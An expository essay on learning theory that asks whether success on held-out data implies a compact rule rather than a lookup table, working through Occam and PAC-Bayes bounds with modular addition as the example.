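# Why lookup tables fail on new data, and what success on new data says about a compact internal model

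## What a lookup table is, and what a held-out test proves

In machine learning, the learner is a program that receives a list of inputs with their correct answers and returns a function that maps any input to an answer. Learning theory is the mathematical study of when such functions also answer correctly on inputs outside the list. In learning theory, the list is called the training sample and the function is called a hypothesis (textbooks also write "predictor" or "classifier"). Two hypotheses can return the same answers in different ways. One might compute each answer from its input by a short procedure, while another might store inputs with their answers and search the store. When a system does well on new inputs, people often conclude that it has learned the procedure. How well supported that conclusion is depends on what learning theory can prove and on what researchers have found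 inside trained networks.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, describes a spam filter that memorizes every e-mail the user has marked as spam and searches among them whenever a new one arrives. A spam message with one word changed gets through. The filter is a lookup table, a hypothesis that stores input-answer pairs and has no rule for any other input. For those inputs it may return a blank or a default answer that ignores the input.

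Addition modulo 113 takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, adds them, and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. A full lookup table needs a row for each of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, while the rule takes nine characters in Python, `(a+b)%113`. The task comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) on 30% of the pairs, tested them on the rest, and worked out from the weights how the networks compute the sums. The running example from here on is a learner trained on 3,830 pairs, which is 30% of the total.

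### Whether behaviour reveals structure

The general question belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what makes something an agent. Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth described the desired result: if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states, it very probably contains a model of the world and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system grows or the selection on it gets harsher. The model and the search process must be actual parts of the system, each exchanging information with the rest only through a narrow interface. For the search process, a goal goes in and a plan comes out. Wentworth gives "no credit" to proofs that a system merely acts as if it had such parts, and puts the good regulator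 theorem, which people often cite as proof that controllers need models, in that category.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) proposes running every policy (anything that turns observations into actions) in many environments, filtering for the ones that score well, and asking what internal structure they have. But for any policy that scores well, there can be a lookup table that lists each possible sequence of observations with the action to take next, and it scores exactly as well. Altair considers such a table to have no structure, so a high score alone cannot imply structure.

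A complete table of 12,769 correct sums does no adding itself, though it seems right that whoever filled it in had to add.

*Behavior versus structure*, by Altair's research group Dovetail, gives a reason to care how a system produces its answers, even when they match another system's. Quicksort and bubblesort sort lists by different steps, which doesn't matter here because they agree on every list. But a system has usually been tested on only some of its possible inputs. The observed answers may not determine what it will do on the rest, but its internal mechanism does.

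Altair suggests two ways to rule out lookup tables. The first is to cap the length of the policy's description. A table needs a row for every observation sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. With two possible observations per step, fifty steps already give about 10^15 rows. If the table's behaviour can be compressed, the policies under the cap may include a compressed version, and that shorter policy would have the structure of the compression. Wentworth also expects a proof to use compression. Altair's second idea is to require robustness by enlarging the set of environments until any finite table lacks rows that it needs. Altair says this is neither a theorem nor yet a conjecture, since most of the objects lack definitions, although description length has an exact one.

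### Counting the bits in a hypothesis

To count bits one needs a code, and the useful codes are prefix-free: no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each codeword ends. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. Kraft's inequality limits how short the codewords can be. If they have lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, then

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1.

The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) give a geometric proof of the inequality. The proof treats each codeword as the start of a binary fraction. Fractions that start with 10 fill the interval from 1/2 to 3/4, those that start with 110 fill the interval from 3/4 to 7/8, and a codeword of L bits corresponds to an interval of length 2^(−L). In a prefix-free code these intervals never overlap, and they all lie between 0 and 1, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, for any list of codeword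 lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can lay out the intervals without overlap and read off a prefix-free code.

A probability distribution also divides up a total of 1, so code lengths and probabilities are interchangeable. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives both conversions. A codeword of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L), and an outcome of probability P gets a codeword of −log₂ P bits, rounded up. In the running example, each of the 113 answers is equally likely, so a label takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits before rounding and 7 bits as a separate codeword. Encoding all 3,830 training labels as a single message requires rounding up only once, so it takes 26,122 bits instead of 26,810.

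Hypotheses can also be given codewords, and a hypothesis's description length is the length of its codeword. Few hypotheses can have short descriptions, whatever the code. At most 2^k can have a length of k bits or less, so at most 1,024 can be described in ten bits or less.

The code determines which hypotheses get short descriptions. Grünwald (2004), in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, points out that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another. Someone who chose the code after seeing the data could assign the codeword 0 to the full table of sums and call it a one-bit hypothesis. The proofs therefore require a code fixed before the data are seen. Yang and colleagues read such a code as a built-in preference that treats shorter descriptions as more plausible in advance. Grünwald argues more carefully, and probably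 rightly, that preferring simple hypotheses is a good strategy when data are few and does not require believing that the world is simple.

Once we choose a code, we can measure the difference in size between the table and the rule. The Python rule has nine characters, which take 72 bits at eight bits each, assuming the reader already has Python. The full table has 12,769 answers at about 6.82 bits each, or about 87,087 bits in total. The inputs need no storage because the answers are listed in a fixed order.

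Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* uses this growth to turn Altair's cap into a test. Harwood's table stores a codeword for every input and every output. If a table holds N pairs and nothing in it repeats, it has 2N different entries, and the best code uses log₂ 2N bits for each, for a total of 2N log₂ 2N bits. For a hundred inputs and a hundred outputs of a billion bits each, a naive table takes 200 billion bits, while Harwood's lower bound is only about 1,529 bits because it leaves out the program that expands codewords into the long strings. The bound is still valid, so if a black box answers N such questions correctly and its program is known to be shorter than the bound for N pairs, the program is not a table of this kind. As Harwood notes, it may still be a different function that agrees with the intended one on the tested inputs. The argument also requires knowing the program's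 length, which nobody can determine from the answers.

In the discussion under the post, a reader objected that table and rule are ends of a spectrum. Harwood accepted that hybrids exist but still applied the distinction to their parts. An easy hybrid for modular addition adds the two numbers as ordinary integers, then looks up the sum in a table with 225 rows, one for each sum from 0 to 224. That table takes about 1,535 bits, so the hybrid stores far more than the nine-character rule and far less than the full table, and part of it does compute the addition.

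### Risk and the held-out test

Learning theory measures success by risk, the probability that a hypothesis errs on a fresh input from the same distribution as the training data, or the expected loss when losses are graded. In the running example, each of the 12,769 pairs is equally likely. The 3,830 training pairs are independent draws, meaning that no draw depends on the earlier ones, so the same pair can turn up twice. Nanda and colleagues instead picked a subset without repeats and tested on every pair outside it. That is a sensible design for an experiment, but the standard proofs assume independence. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the framework.

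Risk is usually unobservable, because nobody knows the distribution. What one can observe is how many errors a hypothesis makes on a sample. Suppose that someone fixes a hypothesis first and only then draws k fresh examples. Each example is now a coin flip that comes up "error" with probability equal to the risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far the observed error rate can fall below the true one. The chance that it falls short by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). Set that chance equal to a small number δ, solve for ε, and the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ

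risk ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2k).

For k = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the square root is 0.039, so a hypothesis that makes no errors on 1,000 fresh examples has a risk of at most 3.9%, with 95% confidence.

A direct argument gives a much tighter bound for a perfect score. A hypothesis with risk r answers all thousand correctly with probability (1 − r)^1000, which is at most e^(−1000r). That limit falls to 5% at r = ln(20)/1000, so the bound on r becomes 0.30%. Hoeffding's bound is looser near zero but covers any number of errors. Langford gives the example of a forecaster that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence, the square-root formula, applied in both directions, puts its risk between 26% and 50%, while an exact calculation puts it between 30% and 47%.

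These formulas do not depend on the complexity of the hypothesis, whether measured by number of parameters or description length, or on how many alternatives the learner passed over. A network with a billion weights and a nine-character rule get the same 0.30% for the same perfect score. This makes the held-out test a very strong tool. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes splitting data into training and test sets as the one trick that machine learning depends on.

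However, the guarantee holds only if the hypothesis is chosen before the test examples are drawn. A table built from the thousand test answers would score perfectly on them, whatever its risk. Hardt reports a milder form of this problem with public benchmarks, where researchers who compete on one test set for long enough may end up fitting their models to it. The training sample doesn't meet the condition, because the learner picks its hypothesis to fit those examples. A guarantee based on training error alone has to account for that choice.

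### What a perfect score leaves open

A held-out test can detect a table that contains only the training data. In the running example, such a table has at most 3,830 rows, which cover 30% of the pairs. The chance that twenty freshly drawn pairs are all in the table is at most about 3 in 100 billion. So a hypothesis that gets a thousand freshly drawn sums right is not a table of the training data with blanks elsewhere.

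A held-out score alone cannot distinguish the rule from a complete lookup table. A table with all 12,769 rows has zero risk, passes every test, and earns the same bound as the rule, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the count of right and wrong answers. Even a table that lacks 13 of the rows and gets those wrong still passes a thousand-question test without an error 36% of the time. Inferring a compact rule from the score therefore requires another premise, such as a limit on how many bits the hypothesis could have stored. A learner that has seen only 3,830 pairs could not have copied the complete table from its data, but that is a fact about the learner and its sample, not the score, so using it requires a separate argument.

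The bound applies only to the distribution that the training pairs came from. It holds on average over that distribution, which mixes pairs the learner has already seen with pairs the training sample happened to miss. It doesn't cover inputs that the training distribution never produces. For example, if training and test pairs come only from the 6,441 pairs whose sum is at most 112, ordinary addition, without the subtraction, fits any training sample, passes any held-out test, and has zero risk. This rule is shorter than the correct one and is not a lookup table, but under the uniform distribution over all pairs it fails on the other 6,328, a risk of 49.6%.

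Yang and colleagues found a less artificial case. They compared ordinary chain-of-thought models, which read everything written so far in a computation, with recursive models, which solve each subproblem in a fresh context and pass back only the answer. The chain-of-thought models needed more samples to match the recursive models on the training distribution. On computations only modestly longer than those in training, the chain-of-thought models' accuracy collapsed, while the recursive models stayed accurate. A model that reads the full text can learn to copy the value of an inner subproblem if that value equals the final answer throughout the training data. A predictor that copies and one that follows the intended rule can both fit the data and get comparable guarantees. Those guarantees don't show that the two will disagree on other inputs. Altair's demand for robustness across a widening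 set of environments concerns those other inputs, and a held-out test on the original distribution provides no evidence about them.

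## The Occam bound and why it says nothing for a table

A learner picks its hypothesis to fit the training sample, so a low training error may only mean that it had many hypotheses to choose from. The Occam bound is a theorem that corrects for this choice. The correction grows with the description length of the hypothesis, so the bound gives a useful guarantee for a short rule but not for a table of the training data.

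### From one hypothesis to all of them

If we choose a hypothesis before drawing the n training examples, its training error is an average of n independent values, each 0 or 1, just as a test error is. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its risk exceeds its training error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). We call a sample misleading for the hypothesis if this happens.

A learner might return any of a great many hypotheses, so one wants a sample that is misleading for none of them. Here the union bound helps: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With 1,000 hypotheses and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the chance of a sample that misleads about any of them is at most one in a thousand. For an infinite list, equal chances would add up to infinity, so the shares have to shrink, and a prefix-free code provides shares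 that shrink fast enough. Give a hypothesis with an L-bit codeword the share δ · 2^(−L). By Kraft's inequality, all the shares together come to at most δ. Now set e^(−2nε²) equal to the share and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the code satisfies

risk ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This is the formula for the held-out test with L ln 2 added. The bound covers all hypotheses at once, so it holds no matter how the learner picked its hypothesis or how long it searched.

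Hypotheses without training errors get a better guarantee, by the argument that gave the tighter bound for a perfect test score. With n examples, that argument limits the chance of a perfect score to (1 − r)^n, or at most e^(−rn), and setting the latter equal to the share gives

risk ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) presents a version of the bound for a finite list of hypotheses, with the logarithm of the list's size in place of L ln 2. This is the special case where all codewords have the same length. Rudin and Carlson note that it becomes vacuous when the list is infinite. The weighted version still applies because code lengths can grow along the list.

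*Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987) proves that any efficient method that always finds a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations yields a learner in Leslie Valiant's sense. Such a learner must, with high probability, return a hypothesis of low risk after a manageable number of examples and a manageable amount of computing. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* (Li, Tromp and Vitányi) defines "nearly shortest" to mean that, for m examples and a target rule of s bits, the hypothesis may have up to m^α · s^β bits, where α must be less than 1. The description may therefore grow with the sample, but more slowly.

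A table's description grows in proportion to the sample, which would require α = 1. The number of examples the theorem requires contains the exponent 1/(1 − α), so it goes to infinity as α approaches 1. Even moderate growth in the description greatly increases this number. For a 200-bit target with β = 1 and both the risk and δ at 5%, the theorem requires about 5,500 examples if α = 0 and about 31 million if α = 1/2.

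### The arithmetic for a rule and for a table

With yes-or-no labels, a table for a sample of n different inputs has to store n bits, so L is at least n. The n under the root then cancels, and the correction is at least √(ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59 however large the sample is, while random guessing has an error of only 0.5. The exact calculation, which keeps (1 − r)^n instead of approximating it with an exponential, gives an error limit of 1 − δ^(1/n)/2 when L = n. This is still slightly above one half, so the argument can't guarantee that a table does better than random guessing.

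Each new example provides one bit of evidence but also lengthens the table's description by one bit. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* applies the same calculation to a coin that lands HTTHHT. A program that stores the six outcomes gives them 64 times the probability that a fair coin does. It is also six bits longer, which makes it 64 times less plausible in advance, so the two factors cancel. Without the penalty for length, people would eventually conclude that every fair coin is fixed.

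In the running example, 3,830 independent draws from 12,769 pairs produce about 3,309 different pairs. Their labels take 6.82 bits each, about 22,600 bits in total. A real table must also record which pairs it holds, which takes about 10,500 more bits. For the rule, 200 bits is a generous allowance, since the Python version took 72 and the rest leaves room for an end marker or a more verbose language. The hybrid, which adds the two integers and looks up the sum in 225 rows, needs about 1,535 bits for the rows and perhaps 100 for the addition. With δ = 5%, the bounds are as follows.

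| Hypothesis that fits all 3,830 examples | Bits | Square-root form | Zero-error form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | 200 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid of addition and a 225-row table | 1,635 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Training table, labels only | 22,600 | 1.43 | 4.09 |
| Training table, labels and which pairs it holds | 33,100 | 1.73 | 5.99 |
| Complete table of all sums | 87,087 | 2.81 | 15.8 |

Risk cannot exceed 1, so the bounds in the last three rows are vacuous. The exact calculation brings them just below 1. It gives a bound of 98.3% when only the labels are counted, slightly better than the 99.1% error rate of a blind guess among 113 answers. The improvement comes from the roughly 521 draws that repeat an earlier pair, which the table gets right without storing anything new. When the record of which pairs the table holds is also counted, the bound rises to 99.7%, which is worse than guessing.

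By the same formula, guaranteeing a risk below 5% from 3,830 examples requires a hypothesis that fits them all and takes at most 271 bits, about a hundredth of what the training labels take as a plain message.

Storing even one example can raise the bound. Suppose one training label was mistyped. A learner could keep the 200-bit rule and accept one training error, or it could store that pair and its label as an exception, which takes about 20.5 more bits. The exception lowers the training error by 0.03 percentage points but raises the square-root term by 0.67 points, so a learner that minimizes the bound accepts the error. The philosopher of science Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, studies learners of this kind, which minimize training error plus a penalty, and summarizes the resulting advice as "trade fit for simplicity".

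### A high limit is not a high risk

The complete table never makes a mistake, yet it has the worst Occam bound of the five. The bound is only an upper limit on risk, and the table's limit of 2.81 is compatible with any risk, including zero. The hybrid also makes no mistakes, and its limit is 30%.

Upper limits of this kind are often far too high because they must hold for every possible distribution, including ones nobody expects to meet. Sterkenburg (2023), in the first part of *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, lists this among the possible reservations about such guarantees and cites experiments from the early 1990s in which learners needed much smaller samples than the theory required.

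A table can still have a weaker guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a learner called Memorize, which stores the training data and answers 0 for everything else. If the possible inputs can be listed, even in an infinite list, its risk approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows. But the sample needed to get close can be arbitrarily large, depending on the unknown distribution, because a table's error rate depends on how much probability lies on the inputs it has not stored. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David take the example as a reason to doubt the value of guarantees about the limit, which seems right for anyone with a finite sample.

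The theorem also works in only one direction. If a hypothesis is short and fits the sample, its risk is probably low, but low risk implies nothing about length. The complete table has zero risk and takes 87,087 bits. So the Occam bound can't justify inferring a compact rule from success on new data, because it assumes compactness. Some theorems do go from learning to compression, such as the one in Keinath-Esmail (2023), *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. They show that if a whole class of hypotheses is learnable, some learner compresses, but they don't concern the description length of a particular hypothesis that did well.

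### No free lunch

Proving that a table can't predict unseen labels takes a different argument, which also applies to every other learner. After training in the running example, about 9,460 pairs remain unseen. If their labels could be anything, there are 113^9,460 ways to assign them. Each of the 113 possible labels occurs equally often at any given unseen pair, so whatever a learner answers for that pair is right in exactly 1/113 of the labellings. Its accuracy on unseen pairs, averaged over all labellings, is therefore 1/113. This holds for a table that answers 0 when it finds no entry, for a random guess, and for `(a+b)%113`.

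This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) conclude in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that a preference for simple hypotheses does no better than guessing when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible target functions. Any learner that beats chance on unseen inputs does so because its way of predicting their labels suits the labels that actually occur. A bare lookup table can only give its default answer for those inputs.

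This result and the Occam bound are both correct. The bound holds for every possible labelling and puts the risk of a 200-bit rule that fits the sample at 4% or less. On the uniform average, such a rule gets 112 out of 113 unseen pairs wrong, but a short rule almost never fits the sample under that average. At most 2^200 hypotheses have descriptions of 200 bits or less, while 3,309 labels can come out in about 2^22,568 equally likely ways, so the chance that any short hypothesis fits them all is at most 2^(−22,368), or about 1 in 10^6,733. A sample that a short hypothesis fits by luck is one of the misleading samples that the theorem excludes, and the theorem allows these a total probability of up to δ, which is 5% here.

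Someone who sees a 200-bit rule fit all 3,309 labels, and still maintains that the unseen labels could equally well be anything, has to believe in a coincidence of that size. Most people would reasonably give up the uniform average instead, but that is a step beyond the theorem. The 95% in the bound applies to samples before anyone draws them. Sterkenburg points out that concluding "this rule, which fits this sample, has a low risk" takes further reasoning, such as R. A. Fisher's disjunction that either the risk is low or something exceptional has happened. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Sterkenburg quotes, says that if someone picks a small set of hypotheses before looking at the data, and "by good fortune" one of them agrees closely with the data, then it will probably do well on new data. The theory doesn't specify which small set to pick.

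### Can a table have a short name?

Philosophers' main objection to reading the bound as a defence of simplicity is that description length depends on the code, and Sterkenburg accepts this objection for single hypotheses. For example, if the table that stores the training data gets the one-bit codeword 0, the zero-error form of the bound gives a risk of at most 0.1%, which is absurd because the table is blank for three quarters of the pairs.

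The absurd result comes from choosing the codeword after seeing the sample. The derivation applied Hoeffding's inequality to hypotheses whose shares of δ did not depend on the data. If the large share depends on the sample, then whenever a sample is misleading, the short codeword goes to the hypothesis that wrongly looks good on it, and the union bound no longer limits the chance of being misled. Sterkenburg discusses a similar trick, in which someone adds a perfectly fitting hypothesis to the list after seeing the sample. He thinks it rests on a misunderstanding, since the guarantee concerns a list written before the sample arrives.

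Now suppose that someone gives the name 0 to one particular table in advance. The guarantee for that table is then valid, and every other hypothesis needs only one more bit, because its codeword must now start with 1. For the 200-bit rule, this raises the square-root bound from 0.1360 to 0.1363. But if the labels can be anything, the chance that this table matches all 3,309 of them is 1 in 113^3,309. No code has enough short names for all the tables that might turn out to fit. So for almost all ways of labelling the 3,309 pairs, a learner that can store whatever labels it receives must return a hypothesis of about 22,600 bits or more. The counting argument against tables therefore does not depend on the choice of language.

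Learning theory can measure this without codes, using the VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of hypotheses is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Tables with n rows can label any n inputs in every way, so their VC dimension is at least n, and it is infinite if the number of rows and inputs is unlimited. By a central theorem of the field, training error is a reliable guide to risk throughout a class, whatever the distribution, exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg argues that this is the notion of simplicity the theory actually supports, because it doesn't change when the hypotheses are redescribed, and that it applies to classes rather than single hypotheses. It doesn't always match intuitive simplicity. For example, the sine curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite because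 a suitable α can reproduce any finite labelling of suitably placed points.

The choice of language still matters for comparing one short rule with another. Suppose a second language has a built-in operation that adds modulo 113 and then renames the answers according to a fixed, random-looking permutation. Specifying one permutation of 113 items takes about 612 bits. In this language the scrambled sum takes 200 bits to write, while ordinary modular addition, which has to undo the scrambling, takes 812. On 3,830 correct sums, the zero-error bound for ordinary addition is 3.7% in the first language and 14.8% in the second, and both bounds are valid. With 50,000 examples they are 0.3% and 1.1%. The gap shrinks as data accumulate, as long as each language can express the other's operations in a fixed number of bits.

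In 1978, before the Occam bound had its name, Judea Pearl proved that restricting a learner to hypotheses with short descriptions makes its results more credible, but he noted that any set of equally many hypotheses would have done as well. Daniel Herrmann turned this into an "Anti-Occam" algorithm in 2020, which considers only the most complex hypotheses and gets the same guarantee. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that such an algorithm is not well defined, since there may be no longest description to start from. They also see a practical advantage in short descriptions. A learner that doesn't know where the target is can start at length zero and raise the limit until the target is included, whereas a set of hypotheses picked for other reasons may never include it. But they agree with Herrmann that none of this shows simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

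Sterkenburg argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that measuring each computable hypothesis by its shortest program in a universal programming language does not give an objective notion of simplicity either. He argues that it amounts to an assumption of its own, which he calls effectiveness.

John Norton, another philosopher of science, concludes that description length is a good guide only when background facts make true hypotheses short in the chosen language. On this view, the bound justifies simplicity only for people who already believe that the world is simple. Sterkenburg thinks this is too coarse. He argues that when a collection of hypotheses is too rich for training error to be a reliable guide across all of it, a learner can get a guarantee from training error only by dividing the collection into parts and penalizing the more complex ones, whether or not the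 truth lies in a simple part. He proves that a learner which only minimizes training error cannot have the guarantee, but concedes that he has no proof that every learner with the guarantee must trade fit for simplicity. The person who sets up the problem also still has to choose how to divide the collection.

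## PAC-Bayes bounds and the cost of moving away from a prior

The Occam bound needs a codeword for each hypothesis, which suits programs and tables better than neural networks, because no finite codeword can specify an arbitrary real-valued weight exactly. One solution is to restrict the weights to a few values. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, considers a network with 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1, that classifies 10,000 images perfectly. At one bit per weight, the square-root term comes to 5.9, not the 13.58 that Alquier prints. A million images would reduce it only to 0.59, still above the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss. The bound counts a full bit for every weight, even one whose sign affects none of the answers.

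PAC-Bayes bounds put a smaller penalty on weights that matter less. David McAllester named them in the late 1990s, although *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) traces the idea to earlier work on description length. The learner ends with a probability distribution over hypotheses, called the posterior, instead of a single hypothesis. To answer a question, it draws a hypothesis from the posterior and uses that hypothesis's answer. The prior is another distribution over the same hypotheses, and it must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Both names come from Bayesian statistics, but the posterior need not follow Bayes' rule and the prior need not reflect anyone's beliefs.

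The posterior's price is its KL divergence from the prior, which is the average, over hypotheses drawn from the posterior, of

ln(posterior probability / prior probability).

Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and infinite if the posterior can produce a hypothesis that the prior rules out. McAllester's bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors at once:

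average risk ≤ average training error + √((KL + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)).

Matthias Seeger and John Langford found a tighter form, which Andreas Maurer later improved slightly. It measures the gap between two error rates q and p by the KL divergence between two biased coins, kl(q|p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The bound is then

kl(average training error | average risk) ≤ (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

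If the average training error is zero, the left side equals −ln(1 − average risk), so the average risk is at most about (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n. This is the PAC-Bayes counterpart of the zero-error Occam bound.

### The proof

Olivier Catoni's version of the bound has the simplest proof, and Alquier's tutorial starts with it. The bound uses a positive number λ, chosen before seeing the data.

A hypothesis's gap is its risk minus its training error. For any fixed hypothesis, the exponential form of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average of e^(λ·gap) over all possible samples by e^(λ²/8n). The same bound holds after averaging over hypotheses drawn from the prior. Because the prior does not depend on the sample, the two averages can be taken in either order. The prior's average of e^(λ·gap), which varies from sample to sample, therefore has a mean of at most e^(λ²/8n).

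The next step, the change of measure, moves from the prior to the posterior. For any function f of the hypothesis and any posterior,

posterior average of f ≤ KL + ln(prior average of e^f).

To see why, we can subtract KL from the left side, which gives the posterior average of ln(e^f × prior probability / posterior probability). An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so this is at most the logarithm of the posterior average of e^f × prior/posterior. That posterior average is at most the prior average of e^f. This argument doesn't depend on how the learner chose the posterior. Now let f be λ times the gap.

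Markov's inequality finishes the proof. A quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the prior average from the first step is at most e^(λ²/8n)/δ. Putting this into the change of measure and dividing by λ gives

average risk ≤ average training error + (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/8n.

The best λ would turn the last two terms into √((KL + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). But that λ depends on KL, which depends on the data, and λ must be chosen without using the data. McAllester's version removes λ by adding extra logarithms to the bound.

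The Occam bound is the case where the posterior puts all its probability on one hypothesis. If the prior gives each hypothesis with an L-bit codeword probability 2^(−L), the KL divergence is ln(2^L) = L ln 2, and the best λ gives the Occam formula. When codewords differ in length, the union bound can use a separate λ for each hypothesis, which makes it slightly tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound. For the 200-bit rule in the running example, the square-root form gives 0.149 under McAllester's bound and 0.136 under Occam's, and the zero-error form gives 3.8% and 3.7%.

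PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter when many hypotheses fit the sample. Suppose 1,024 programs of 200 bits each fit it. A posterior that chooses evenly among them has a penalty of 190 bits, instead of 200 for a single program, because the penalty depends only on their combined prior probability.

### What a weight costs

With continuous weights, the good hypotheses fill a region, and the posterior can spread over it. Take a single weight whose prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the posterior is a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, then

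KL = m²/2σ² + ½ (s²/σ² − 1 − ln(s²/σ²)).

The posterior's width s is the amount of noise added to the trained weight. If the network still answers correctly with a lot of noise, s can be large and the weight adds little to the KL divergence. For σ = 1 and m = 1, the formula reduces to ln(1/s) + s²/2. The table gives the KL divergence per weight and the Seeger–Langford bound for a network with 1,000 such weights, assuming the noisy network makes no errors on 3,830 examples and δ is 5%.

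| Noise added to each weight (s) | Bits per weight | Bound on average risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 70% |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 84% |
| 0 (exact value) | infinite | 100% |

Specifying a weight to one more decimal digit takes about 3.3 more bits. A common choice, which Alquier uses, is s = σ/√n. This takes about ½ log₂ n bits per weight plus a term for the distance from the prior mean, for a total of about 6 bits per weight here. Networks with redundant weights can need fewer bits, and for them a number called the learning coefficient replaces half the weight count in this calculation.

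The infinite value in the last row is an artefact of KL divergence, which, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out, compares only densities and ignores distances between hypotheses. A posterior on one exact value therefore has infinite KL divergence from the prior even if all the nearby values work equally well. Adding noise avoids this but usually introduces some training errors, and the bound then covers only the noisy network, not the one that training produced.

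### Why arbitrary labels are expensive

Suppose the inputs come from a set so large that none repeats, and each gets one of 113 labels at random. No hypothesis then has a risk below 112/113. If a posterior still fits 3,830 examples without error, the left side of the Seeger–Langford form is ln 113 ≈ 4.73. The bound can then hold only if KL is at least 3,830 × ln 113 − 7.8 ≈ 18,098 nats, or 26,110 bits. In at least 95% of samples, any such posterior therefore has a KL at least this large, whatever prior was fixed in advance. This is almost the 26,122 bits needed to send the labels as a plain message, so the counting argument against tables carries over from codes to priors.

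The theorem fixes only the total KL divergence from the prior, not the precision of each weight. The common claim that storing arbitrary labels needs exact weights, while a rule leaves them some slack, is therefore a reasonable heuristic rather than a consequence of the theorem. In a network with 2,000 weights, 26,110 bits is about 13 bits per weight, which with m = 1 means a noise tolerance of about 0.0001 prior standard deviations. With 100,000 weights, it is only 0.26 bits per weight, and a noise level of about 0.6 prior standard deviations is enough to produce that. The divergence can also come from weights that are far from their prior means but not precise.

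Noise tolerance, too, depends on a network's weights as well as the function they compute. In networks with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten changes how much noise each of those weights tolerates but doesn't change any answer. So fragile weights don't prove that a network has memorized labels. A large network could also store many labels without any weight being very fragile.

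### Priors fitted to part of the data

The proof requires a prior that doesn't depend on the sample used in the bound, but the prior can depend on other data. One can therefore split the sample, train on one half, centre the prior on the result, and apply the bound to the other half. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, credit the idea to Ambroladze and colleagues (2007). They note that splitting loses a factor of 2 in the bound, but the bound is often substantially better in practice because the prior is much better informed.

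In the running example, each half has 1,915 pairs. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, the prior and posterior have the same width, and training on the remaining data moves each weight by a tenth of that width. The KL divergence is then 1,000 × 0.01/2 = 5, or about 7 bits. If the noisy network makes no errors on the second half, its average risk is at most 0.65%. The bound for the 200-bit rule, based on its description length alone, is 3.7%, even though it uses all 3,830 pairs.

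If the learner stops after the first half, the KL divergence is zero and the bound falls to 0.39%. This is essentially a held-out test, since the hypothesis doesn't depend on the second half. The direct formula for a perfect score on 1,915 fresh examples gives 0.16%, so here PAC-Bayes gives a looser bound from the same test.

A small KL divergence from such a prior means that the second half changed the hypothesis little, not that the hypothesis is short. As in any held-out test, the complete table of sums would do as well as the nine-character rule. Its 87,087 bits would already be in the prior, so they wouldn't increase the bound. A table of the training data would hold only about 14% of the pairs after 1,915 draws, so the learner would either make errors on most of the second half or store the missing answers, which would increase the KL divergence.

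### A simple task that the bound cannot explain

A threshold function on the whole numbers outputs −1 for numbers up to some k and +1 above it. Suppose a learner sees 50 labelled numbers and returns any threshold that fits them. The returned threshold can be wrong only on numbers between it and the true one. For its risk to exceed 25%, a stretch of numbers next to the true threshold, on one side, must hold at least 25% of the probability and contain none of the 50 examples. This happens with probability at most 2 × 0.75^50, about one in a million, however large the numbers are.

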